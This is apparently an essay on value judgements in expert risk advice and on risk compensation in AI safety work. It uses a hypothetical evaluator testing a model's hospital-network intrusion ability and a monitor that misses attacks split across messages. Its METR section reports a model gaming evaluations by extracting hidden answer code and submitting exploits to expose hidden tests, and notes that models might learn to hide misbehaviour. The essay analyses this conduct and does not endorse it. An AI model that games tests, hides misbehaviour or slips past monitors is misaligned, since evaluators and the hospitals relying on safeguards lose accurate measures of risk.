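Decision theory gives a rule for how much evidence a warning needs. Suppose Pell thinks there is a probability p that the model can break into an ordinary hospital network. Let c_false alarm be the loss if she warns Dunmore and the danger is not real, and let c_miss be the loss if she says nothing and the danger is real. For simplicity, suppose there is no loss if she is right.

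The expected cost of warning is then (1 − p) × c_false alarm, and the expected cost of saying nothing is p × c_miss. Pell should warn when saying nothing has the higher expected cost, which happens when

p > c_false alarm / (c_false alarm + c_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Suppose p is 10 percent and a false alarm costs 1 unit.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of saying nothing | Decision |
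|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/51, or about 2% | 0.9 | 5 | Warn |
| 4 | 1/5, or 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 | Do not warn |

Two advisers could therefore agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about whether to warn. They would disagree about how bad it is to delay a product compared with exposing patients' records, and about whose losses to count. Dunmore bears most of the losses from false alarms, while hospitals bear most of the losses from misses. A manager who counts only the company's losses might arrive at a ratio of 1 to 4, and someone who also counts the patients' might arrive at 1 to 50.

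### Reporting the probability instead

Perhaps Pell could avoid choosing a ratio by reporting "10 percent" and leaving the rest to Dunmore. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey recommended this division of labour in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses must make value judgements, and concluded that accepting them is not a scientist's job.

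He imagined a laboratory testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the vaccine, it will make the wrong decision for one of them. If it instead tells them the probability that the vaccine is safe, each can decide according to what is at stake.

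Rudner had already considered this proposal. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 10 percent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 10 percent, and she could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that those difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks do not give a probability for each law.

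How much Rudner's objection matters depends on the size of the possible error. If the true figure might be 8 or 12 percent, Pell can write "10 percent", because no reader with a threshold of 2 or 20 percent would decide differently. But if her evidence fits anything from 1 to 30 percent, "10 percent" could mislead people badly. She should give the range instead, although deciding how wide to make it raises the same problem. In many cases the remaining value judgement will be too small to affect anyone's decision, but in a close case it could affect one.

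Clients also limit how advisers can express uncertainty. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele revives Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which advisers must report their results. Dunmore's release form might offer Pell three boxes marked low, medium and high risk. If her range covers two boxes, she has to choose one, and to choose sensibly she must consider which mistake would be worse.

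Jeffrey's proposal has a different weakness when the client is a company. The doctor in his example is trying to protect the child, so we can trust her to weigh the child's safety. We can't assume the same of Dunmore and the hospitals. If Pell gives the managers only a probability, she avoids imposing her own values but leaves the moral judgement to the people who gain most from a release.

### Choices made during the research

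Rudner looked for values at the end of an investigation, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argued that the same problem arises earlier. She used studies of dioxins, toxic chemicals that can cause cancer, to show how the consequences of error bear on how scientists choose a method, describe the data and interpret the results.

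In one case involving dioxin, pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from the same rats on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Some slides were borderline. Counting these as tumours is more likely to overstate dioxin's danger, and leaving them out is more likely to understate it. Any probability calculated from the counts depends on how the pathologists classified those slides.

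Pell will face a borderline case if the model reaches a server holding patient records but fails to open them. Counting this as a break-in makes a false alarm more likely, and ignoring it makes a miss more likely. She must also decide how many hours to let the model keep trying. Even if she reports a probability at the end, it will still depend on these choices.

*In defence of the value free ideal*, by the German philosopher Gregor Betz (2013), argues that scientists can systematically avoid value-laden decisions by stating their uncertainties and wording their findings carefully. Betz holds up as an example the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments and gives its terms fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent. Unlike Jeffrey, he does not insist that scientists give a single probability. Pell could avoid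 any accusation of taking sides by writing that the model "reached the records server in four of ten trials and opened the records in one".

Hedging of this kind works well for choices the adviser knows she has made. She can report the result under each scoring rule, or release the raw trials so that readers can score them differently. It works less well for tests she never ran. If she stopped every trial after eight hours, she cannot say what the model would have done in twenty. She must also decide which uncertainties to put on the first page, because a report that mentioned all of them there would be unreadable.

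The debate remains open. Sikorski, who defends the value-free ideal, acknowledges that philosophers generally regarded it as obsolete for thirty years, though several have recently viewed it more favourably. Rudner and Douglas seem right that every risk finding requires some judgements about error. But Betz's method lets readers see many of those judgements and replace them with their own, which is most of what Dunmore or a hospital could reasonably want from a value-free finding.

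### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had to make such a judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated the model's task length at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing exploits to reveal the hidden tests.

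METR measures which tasks the model can finish within the rules if it counts cheating as failure, and what the model can get past the scorer by any means if it counts cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the estimate of 71 hours depends on fewer results.

As with Jeffrey's vaccine, users with different purposes need different information. A company buying the model to write software would care most about work done within the rules. Someone worried about hacking might be more interested in the cheating, since hackers also find and exploit bugs. But even they could not take the 270-hour figure at face value, because a model that steals the answer to a test has not shown that it could do the work when there is no answer to steal.

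METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives the lowest of the three estimates, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. People who relied on it alone would be more likely to underestimate the model than to overestimate it. That does not mean METR was biased towards OpenAI, because keeping the rule used for earlier models makes comparison easier and prevents an evaluator from choosing whichever rule gives the result it wants. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

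Publishing all three figures largely answers the objection that METR's scoring rule decided the result. Readers can see how much the rule matters, and METR warned them that none of the figures was robust. At least some of the press coverage conveyed this warning. Transformer put the failure to measure the model in its headline, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) led with the effect of the rules.

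But all three figures depend on some of the same earlier choices. METR had to decide which attempts were cheating, and it could score only the cheating it detected. It also thought the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats. A reader cannot correct for these choices by switching from one published estimate to another.

METR then went beyond reporting figures and judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. Its own test could not support this judgment, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is acceptance in Rudner's sense, because METR decided that the evidence was good enough. It did not give a probability or say how bad it would be to be wrong.

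The judgement may well have been correct. In its earlier report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes and called the model a low-risk improvement. That range is wide, but even its upper end is far below the hundreds of hours that one scoring rule produced for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could have explained its reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol more fully by stating how likely it thought the "Critical" level was and what probability would have led it to warn.

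The report on GPT-5.6 Sol also illustrates Douglas's point about interpretation. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide their misbehavior. Both inferences are reasonable, but someone who feared missing a problem more than raising a false alarm might have been slower to be reassured by the first.

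METR left open whether OpenAI had set its "Critical" level correctly, and whether a company should be building such models at all. An adviser can be completely candid about her uncertainty without saying anything about her client's aims.

### The case for silence about the client's aims

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known argument for experts keeping silent about values in his 1917 Munich lecture "Science as a Vocation". He told students that they could not learn from science how to live or which political cause to serve. He also argued that a professor who preached politics in the lecture room took unfair advantage of students, who had to sit through it and could not answer back.

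Weber thought a scholar can tell someone which means will achieve an end, what else those means will bring about, and whether the person's goals conflict. He also thought teachers should confront students with facts that are inconvenient for the students' own party. By this standard, Pell may tell Dunmore that it cannot both release in six weeks and have a monitor that catches long attacks, but she may not claim that her expertise shows which of the two it ought to want.

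In a 1947 essay, "Scientists and Social Responsibility", the American physicist Percy Bridgman objected to making scientists answer for whatever others did with their discoveries. He argued that they could not foresee most uses, and that trying to control them would leave little time or freedom for science. Since society wanted the discoveries, he thought it should take responsibility for using them well.

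Bridgman's argument suits a physicist who publishes results for everyone better than it suits an adviser, who usually knows her client and often knows what the client plans to do. Bridgman himself took users' aims into account in 1939, when he announced that he would no longer show his laboratory to citizens of totalitarian states or discuss his experiments with them.

A third argument comes from democracy. Suppose a transport minister asks how many deaths a lower speed limit would prevent. If the adviser exaggerates the number because she thinks drivers' time matters very little, she has taken a decision that voters entrusted to the minister. If she gives the right number but adds a lecture on the value of time, she may still be using the authority of her statistics to promote an opinion on a subject in which she has no special expertise.

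In *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal*, Liam Kofi Bright (2018) finds a related argument in the work of the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. Du Bois thought scientists had to keep values out of their work so that the public would continue to trust it and the people best placed to use the information could do so. People who disagree about speed limits can still use the same accident figures, as long as neither side suspects the statistician of working for the other.

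These arguments are good reasons for advisers not to mix opinions with findings, but weaker reasons never to state the opinions. The statistician could publish her figures in one place and her views on speed limits in another. Some people might still trust her figures less, but they might trust her even less if she kept a strong opinion secret and they discovered it later.

### The choice of question

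Silence about a client's aims does not make advice neutral, because the client has usually chosen the question with an aim in mind. Dunmore asked Pell what it had to fix before the release. It did not ask whether hospitals would prefer no release, or whether its rival might agree to a delay. If Pell answers only the question she was asked, however accurately, her work will serve Dunmore's purpose in asking it.

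An article in Physics Today on scientists' conflicting duties points out that "Science with a capital 'S' makes no choices; scientists do make choices." Pell's count of broken networks may favour nobody, but she chose to spend three weeks producing it for Dunmore.

The American political scientist Roger Pielke, in *The Honest Broker* (2007), described four roles that an expert can choose in giving advice.

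| Role | What the expert does | What Pell would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings without regard to any particular decision | Publish a paper on why monitors miss attacks split over many messages |
| Science arbiter | Answers the decision-maker's factual questions | Tell Dunmore how many practice networks the model broke into |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one course of action | Urge Dunmore to finish the repair before release |
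| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Sets out the possible courses and what each would involve | Compare releasing now, releasing first to hospitals' own security teams, and waiting six weeks |

Pielke thought an expert's proper role depended on the situation. If a tornado is approaching a town, everyone wants to survive, so an expert who tells people where it is heading has given them nearly everything they need. In a dispute about abortion, people want different things, and more facts will not settle it. When people share values and the facts are reasonably certain, an expert can act as a pure scientist or an arbiter. Otherwise, he thought she should either advocate openly or help widen the range of options.

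He was most critical of experts who advocate by stealth, claiming only to report the science while using it to push for a decision they already favoured. If Rudner is right that any finding involves some judgement about error, this is harder to detect, because an adviser can move her threshold for evidence a little towards the answer she wants and sincerely believe that she is only being careful. Stating the threshold in advance protects against this better than promising to be neutral.

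Dunmore's managers want Pell to be an arbiter. This would be enough by Pielke's test if everyone affected wanted the same thing, but Dunmore wants an early release and hospitals want a working monitor. Pell should therefore at least describe the alternatives, including ones the managers did not mention. She may not be able to do this well on her own, and Pielke thought honest brokering often needed a group of people with different views.

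### Elected governments and private companies

Most of these arguments were made about public decisions, and some depend on who the client is. Voters authorise a minister to choose between goals for them, but nobody has authorised Dunmore's managers to decide how much risk a hospital should bear. Pell can therefore criticise the managers' decision without taking a public decision away from the people entitled to make it.

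A company has other grounds for making its own decisions. It owns the model, has to obey the law and risks its investors' money. These are good reasons for Pell to keep quiet about Dunmore's prices or the colour of its logo, but much weaker reasons to keep quiet about a decision that endangers people who have no say in it.

One objection is that nobody elected Pell either, and if Dunmore lacks the authority to impose its judgement on hospitals, a small testing company can hardly claim more. This is a good reason for her not to shade a finding to force a delay, because that would impose her judgement secretly. The objection does not apply if she openly tells the managers that she thinks they should wait, because they remain free to disagree. If a regulator or the hospitals can also see her reasons, people with a better claim to decide may have a chance to do so.

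Du Bois's argument from trust holds up best when the client changes. Customers, rivals and officials may all rely on Pell's count, and they disagree about how fast AI should advance. They need to know that she would have reported the same number if she had liked Dunmore's plans. Payment can also threaten that trust, whatever her opinions. An adviser who is silent about her client's aims may look more like an employee than a neutral party.

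Weber's limit on expertise applies to both kinds of client. Pell knows more than the managers about monitors, but she may know no more than they do about whether a race between AI companies will leave the world better off. She can give her opinion on that question as long as she does not present it as a test result.

### A military case against nuclear weapons

In the spring of 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior military officer with access to President Johnson suggest at a party that America might "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam. In *What is JASON?*, Dyson (2003) recalled that he could not tell whether the man was joking. Dyson belonged to JASON, the group of scientists who would propose the sensor barrier that summer. He and three other members, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, decided to study what would happen if the United States used tactical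 nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields rather than cities.

In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) said they wanted to keep to technical military analysis as far as possible and "avoid involvement with political and moral judgments". They assumed that American forces would attack only military targets in the war zone and try to avoid killing civilians.

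They found few good targets. North Vietnamese and Viet Cong soldiers moved in small groups under forest cover, so American forces would have trouble finding enough of them in one place. Nuclear explosions could block trails by blowing down trees, but soldiers could clear most of the routes in about a month, and the same trees could not be blown down again. Replacing the conventional bombing of the North with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

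American forces, by contrast, were concentrated in 14 vulnerable bases. If the Soviet Union supplied the other side with nuclear weapons, a coordinated attack with about 100 of them could essentially destroy America's ability to fight in Vietnam. Dyson and his colleagues concluded that using nuclear weapons would bring the United States no decisive advantage even if the enemy did not respond with its own, and would be disastrous if it did.

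In a short section near the end, the authors predicted that the political effects of using nuclear weapons "would be uniformly bad and could be catastrophic", and in another section they warned that insurgents elsewhere would try to get their own. But they never argued that using nuclear weapons would be wrong.

In a commentary for the Nautilus Institute, a research group that obtained the report under freedom of information law, Weinberg explained why the report left out ethical arguments. He thought they would make readers doubt the authors' impartiality, and that officials would consider themselves just as capable of making ethical judgements. He insisted that the analysis was honest, but admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". If he had expected different conclusions, his ethical objections would have stopped him from helping to write the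 report.

His account separates the two questions about values unusually clearly. The authors' opposition to nuclear weapons determined which question they asked and whether they answered it at all, but it did not necessarily determine the answer. A preference could have influenced their estimate of how fast soldiers could clear a trail, because they had no detailed study to base it on. They chose ten feet per worker per day, called it "only a guess", and said that someone should investigate further. A general who thought the figure too high could redo the calculation, which is the protection that Betz recommends.

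Their silence about ethics had advantages. In *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, Dyson called the study a "hard-boiled military analysis" that would strengthen the case of anyone in the Pentagon who opposed nuclear weapons. An official who dismissed moral objections as soft would still have to answer the study's military argument.

It is unclear whether the study changed anyone's mind. Dyson remembered no official reaction. Seymour Deitchman, who worked with JASON that summer, says in *An Insider's Account* that Defense Secretary McNamara read the results. By his account, Deitchman heard no more talk of nuclear weapons when he returned to the Pentagon in the autumn. He infers that the study had the desired effect, though he warns that his memories were almost forty years old. His interviewer pointed out that military leaders asked for nuclear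 options again in February 1968, during the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh. The study may have helped to quiet talk of nuclear weapons for a time, but it did not end official interest in them.

The silence also misled people. The report's title was public although its contents were secret, and Dyson's friends in France and Italy saw his name on a study of using nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. They naturally suspected that he was in favour of it. Secrecy also weakens the democratic argument for silence. An elected government had the authority to decide, but voters could not judge how it used advice they were not allowed to read.

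Pielke might reasonably call this advocacy by stealth, since the authors had a preferred outcome and presented themselves as technical analysts. That is a little harsh, because they reported what they found and marked their guesses. Still, a reader in the Pentagon would have wanted to know that at least one author would have refused to write a report in favour of the weapons. If advisers write only when they expect to like the answer, their reports can be misleading as a group even if each one is honest.

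A purely military argument against a weapon also holds only while the military facts stay the same. The authors noted that a bomb under development could burrow into the ground before exploding and greatly reduce fallout. They thought attacks on tunnels would still be impractical without many weapons and accurate targeting. Later inventions that solved those problems would have weakened their main argument but not their unstated moral objections.

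Pell could be in the same position. She hopes the model will break into many of her practice networks, because a high count might persuade Dunmore to delay. If the count is low and she has kept her objections to herself, she will have contributed only evidence in favour of the release. Before she starts, she should therefore write down her scoring rules and her threshold for a warning, and send the managers her objections to the race in a separate letter. Then she can report a low count honestly without appearing to have changed her mind about the race.

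## Safety advice that lets a developer release a riskier system

Pell expects her repair of the monitor to cut hospital thefts by Dunmore's million customers from three to one. This assumes that Dunmore keeps the same number of customers, but its managers may decide that a better monitor makes it safe to sell to more people. They should expect three thefts if they have three million customers, as many as before the repair, and five if they have five million.

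Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. It can cancel some or all of a safety improvement, or even leave the overall risk higher than before. If it cancelled all of the improvement from Pell's work, the work would still have some value because three million people would have the model instead of one million, but the hospitals would be no safer than before she started.

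### Safer cars and faster drivers

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. To test such a claim, researchers can compare the actual fall in deaths with the fall engineers would predict if nobody drove differently. If a new guardrail should have cut deaths by 10 percent but they fell by 6 percent, and nothing else changed, drivers cancelled 40 percent of the benefit.

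Later evidence is mixed. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) finds the evidence for a large effect especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Many studies of other activities, including some that followed up Peltzman's, found little or no effect. Trammell still thinks the effect is real, since people would obviously drive more carefully if governments banned seat belts and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. He also suspects that some studies measure the effect too soon, because drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer.

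### One developer's choice

Trammell built a simple model to show when compensation should be large. Outsiders do an amount of safety work, S. A single developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is and how widely it releases it. The system either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The probability that everyone survives is

P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain if C is zero. It becomes less likely as C rises and more likely as S rises.

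The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k. The number k measures how much better the developer thinks life without the system would be than the catastrophe. Trammell chooses the units of C so that one more unit is worth exactly one more unit of value to the developer. Its expected value is therefore

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A higher C makes the prize bigger and survival less likely. To find the best choice, we differentiate with respect to C and set the result to zero:

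e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The part in brackets must be zero, so C + k = S, and the developer chooses C = S − k. If S is no greater than k, the developer releases nothing and everyone survives. If S is greater than k, the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises.

Suppose k is 10. The table shows what the developer does when C has no limit and when C cannot exceed 30.

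| Safety work (S) | C with no limit | Survival | C with a limit of 30 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 30 | 47% |
| 60 | 50 | 43% | 30 | 61% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 30 | 74% |

Doubling S from 20 to 40 would raise survival to 78 percent if the developer left C at 10. Instead, the developer triples C, and survival drops to 47 percent. This choice makes sense by the developer's own standards, because its expected value rises from about 12 to about 19. But people outside the company face the same risk of catastrophe and may get little of that gain.

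Trammell explains the result by comparing safety work to a price cut. If S doubles, the developer can have twice as much capability at the same risk. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper may spend the savings on potatoes or may replace potatoes with carrots. A developer with a positive k is like the shopper who replaces potatoes with carrots, and gives up some safety for more capability. Early aviation was similar. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total.

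The result depends on how the developer values life without AI. If k is zero, the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe, and survival stays at 37 percent whatever S is. If it considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe, safety work makes survival more likely. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical, which seems right. The exact percentages deserve no weight, because they depend on the formula he chose for survival. With another formula he tries, survival stays at 67 percent when k is zero.

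The limit on C matters more. Once the developer reaches it, the developer can't respond to further safety work by raising C, so the whole benefit is a better chance of survival. Airlines are close to this limit today, since passengers would gain very little from reckless flying, while racing drivers are far from it because going slightly faster can win a race. Trammell makes the same point about heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol because its danger puts most people off. He thinks it would eventually kill more if it became exactly as safe as alcohol.

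The model assumes that the safety work comes first and the developer then responds. But if Dunmore has already trained its system, signed up its customers and set a date, Pell's repair can only make that release safer. Dunmore could still take more risk with its next system, so most of the repair's benefit might come in the months before then. Trammell expects that compensation will usually be partial, because of such delays and because many activities are near their limit.

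The model also omits a related problem that economists call crowding out. Dunmore might keep its release plans but move two of its own engineers off safety because Pell is doing their work.

### Competition between developers

A developer may want to keep a safety improvement but feel unable to. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the safety-performance tradeoff model to describe this problem. Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager on an interactive version, asks readers to imagine a breakthrough that lets every company make many of its AI systems behave as intended with little loss of performance. In this scenario, the systems that companies release several years later are as risky as before.

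In the model, each company has a curve showing the best performance it can get at each level of safety. The breakthrough raises the curve, so a company could keep its present performance and be safer. It could also keep its present level of risk and get more performance, and then a rival that chose to be safer may lose.

Suppose Dunmore and its rival will each accept a 10 percent chance of a serious accident to avoid falling behind. A better monitor cuts the risk from their current models to 5 percent. If each can afford to build a stronger model that carries a 10 percent risk with the new monitor, both will release one, and the safety gain will be lost. If neither can, the risk will stay at 5 percent.

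Modeling Cooperation calls the point where more performance becomes prohibitively expensive the performance boundary. Companies at the boundary keep the benefit of safety work. Companies that have stayed below it may cancel out small safety improvements by pursuing more performance, and their total safety rises only when an improvement is large enough to take them to the boundary. Safety research may therefore do the most good among companies that care least about safety, because they are already at the boundary.

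A race between developers is still undesirable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build AI as capable as the best people in every field makes safety research less likely to succeed and adds other dangers, such as nuclear instability. Even if an all-out racer takes no extra risk in response to safety work, it may still be far more dangerous than a careful company that offsets half of its safety gains by taking more risk.

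Trammell and Modeling Cooperation disagree about how often safety work makes things worse overall. Trammell thinks we should typically expect this when a developer is far below its limit and prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. Modeling Cooperation thinks it highly unlikely in practice, because in its model the safety improvement would have to work equally well at every level of performance, and a particular formula would have to decide who wins. The disagreement is partly about whether safeguards keep working as AI systems get stronger. If Pell's monitor works on Dunmore's current model but fails on a much stronger one, it gives Dunmore little reason to build the stronger one, and Trammell's worst case is less likely.

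Safety gains can also survive if someone other than the developer controls the timetable. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company whose regulator decides how it divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra safety research takes computing power only from customers, each new capability arrives on its original date, so the company does not speed up in response. In one scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and customers receive 11.5 percent less service over 18 months. Gan based the scenario on judgements about risk and does not present the figures as estimates. They illustrate how much of a safety gain a fixed timetable could protect, but Dunmore has no regulator of this kind.

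### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety work could be harmful even if nobody decides to take more risk because of it. They imagine a rock climber four feet off the ground who asks you for chalk. You are certain that she will fall eventually. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. Chalk will improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls, and a fall from there could kill her. You should therefore refuse her the chalk.

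Applied to AI, the argument has four premises.

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. The authors suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
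4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion, and they ask readers which premise they would give up. They do not apply the argument to all precautions, because some, such as sterilising a scalpel, do not help make the thing itself more dangerous.

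Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. They have to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because if safety work only makes disasters rarer, AI will have longer to become powerful before the next one. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this claim because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They also think that near-perfect safety gets harder to reach the closer we come, whereas doing damage takes no precision. More powerful AI might help with safety too, but even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, a short lapse could be disastrous.

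These are good reasons to think that safety will never be perfect, but the argument needs more than that. Suppose AI without a safety measure would certainly fail at a power of 10, and with the measure it would either fail at 15 or never fail. If harm is proportional to power, the measure is worthwhile if its chance of preventing failure is more than one in three. If harm grows with the square of power, that chance has to be more than 56 percent. Someone who accepts that failure is possible, or even likely, can therefore still favour the measure. The chance it needs depends on how steeply harm rises with power, which nobody knows.

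Mitigators accept that a failure will happen but deny that a later one must be worse, because we can prepare ways to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation relies on the same fallible people, and that damage is usually harder to undo than to cause. Some losses, such as deaths, are permanent. Mitigation may also delay some failures until AI is much more powerful.

They concede that if we fixed handles to the rock, the climber would be less likely to fall, and she could grab one if she did. She might climb higher and still be in less danger. Many safeguards are more like handles than chalk. A monitor that only makes Dunmore's managers feel confident would be like chalk, but one that also cuts off an attack halfway through would limit the damage even from a stronger model.

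Holists object to judging a safety measure by the first failure alone. Some think a serious failure would teach people more than a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one failure worse, they will make each later failure worse too, though they admit they have no conclusive argument against someone who thinks one bad failure would end AI development for good. Other holists expect AI to do enough good to outweigh an eventual catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider that a gamble, because for every long-term benefit there is a possible long-term harm.

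A third group of holists points to smaller losses that we could prevent before a catastrophe. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village, you should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be a bigger one. The authors agree about the village but think AI is less simple. We can't be sure that a catastrophe is inevitable, and preventing small disasters could bring a large one closer, because AI that seems safe attracts more money.

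This last exchange is the most useful one for Pell. Thefts from hospitals matter whatever happens with AI, so she should not ignore them just to keep the first large failure small. But the paper is right that she should ask whether Dunmore's good safety record will help it raise money for something more dangerous.

One LessWrong reader, who had only skimmed the paper, objected that Cappelen and colleagues had missed the safety measure many people most want, pausing or stopping development. The objection is a good one, because Premise 3 is false of a pause, which keeps the climber at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues also list a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument. Their argument therefore works better against safeguards that keep development going than against safety policy as a whole.

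### Safeguards as a condition of release

AI companies' own rules can make riskier releases depend on safety work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a system or, at the "Critical" level, develops it further. Anyone who supplies a missing safeguard under such rules also removes a reason to delay release or development.

Suppose such a rule allows a release only if the probability of survival is at least 90 percent. Under Trammell's formula, the developer can then raise C to about a tenth of S. If S is 20, it can choose a C of 2.1, and if S doubles, it can choose 4.2. The risk is the same in both cases, so the developer has used all of the extra safety work to increase capability. But the rule still prevents the worse result in the table, where survival fell from 61 to 47 percent, because a company that keeps to a fixed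 standard can cancel at most the whole benefit of a safety improvement.

Real frameworks are looser because they rely on people's judgement of whether safeguards are adequate and do not set a single probability of survival. Companies can also change them, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026. A developer that relaxes its standard when its safeguards improve loses the protection the standard gave.

There is little direct evidence that AI developers behave this way. Trammell gives one possible example. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the models more reliable. He suggests that this may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. That is a plausible guess about their motives, but he doesn't measure the effect.

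In 2024 Trammell guessed that safety concerns were not yet holding AI companies back much, so safety work would have little restraint to undo. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* agreed, and thought companies might continue at nearly full speed until they either succeeded or caused a disaster, in which case safety work would be purely good. Trammell expected restraint to become more common once systems offered enormous benefits and carried serious risks.

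OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety standards. This is evidence against the view that developers release whatever they can build. It also makes compensation a more realistic worry than it was in 2024, because an adviser who helps a withheld model meet such standards may be the reason it is released.

We can't tell from the decision how large the effect is. Measuring it would require knowing what OpenAI would have released without the safety work, when, and how dangerous that release would have been. If advisers repair GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI releases it, the public will face less risk than if OpenAI had released it unrepaired, but perhaps more than if it had never come out. The right comparison depends on whether OpenAI would have released the model unrepaired, which it will never have to decide once the model is repaired.

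Decisions to go ahead are just as hard to interpret. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would have stopped work on GPT-5.6 Sol without METR's judgment that it fell short of the "Critical" level. A company could collect better evidence itself. Dunmore could write down its planned date, number of customers and model before Pell reports, and compare them with its plans a month later. One comparison would prove little, since a rival's launch might also change the plans, but a record of fifty would be useful.

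### How foreseen compensation affects an adviser's responsibility

Pell does not intend Dunmore to take more risk, but people are also responsible for effects they foresee. If a manager has told her that Dunmore will expand from one million customers to five million as soon as the monitor is fixed, she can't count the two thefts she prevents among the first million and ignore the four she should expect among the rest.

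She should also ask what Dunmore would do without her. If it would expand to five million anyway, the old monitor would let through fifteen thieves and the repaired one five, so her repair prevents ten thefts. Compensation counts against the repair only as far as the repair causes the expansion. She therefore has reason to reconsider if Dunmore has a written plan that depends on her repair, but a vague suspicion that it might some day take more risk is a poor reason to leave hospitals with a broken monitor.

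Even if her repair causes the expansion, she is complicit only if the expansion is wrong and she knew, or should have known, about it. Either way, she is responsible for whether she asked about Dunmore's plans before she started.

Compensation affects remedies most directly, because remedies make a riskier release possible. Trammell recommends work that makes a moderately capable system safer when its developer was going to release it anyway, but that does less for a far more capable system the developer is holding back. Other things being equal, Pell should therefore fix the monitor for the model that Dunmore will release in six weeks before she designs one for a model that Dunmore is afraid to train. Trammell acknowledges many other reasons to work on the most capable systems. For example, if fewer people are working on their safety, new work is less likely to crowd out someone else's.

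A verdict of "safe to release" can have a larger effect than the repair, because managers and investors can understand the verdict without understanding the repair. They may also apply it to things Pell never examined, such as a stronger model or a much bigger launch. She can reduce this danger by stating the limits in the verdict, for example that the monitor is adequate for this model with up to a million customers. Dunmore could not then claim that she had approved sales to five million.

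Diagnosing a fault comes between measuring it and fixing it. An explanation of why the monitor fails is mainly a reason for caution until Dunmore acts on it. But if the explanation is clear enough for Dunmore to fix the fault, providing it has much the same effect as making the repair.

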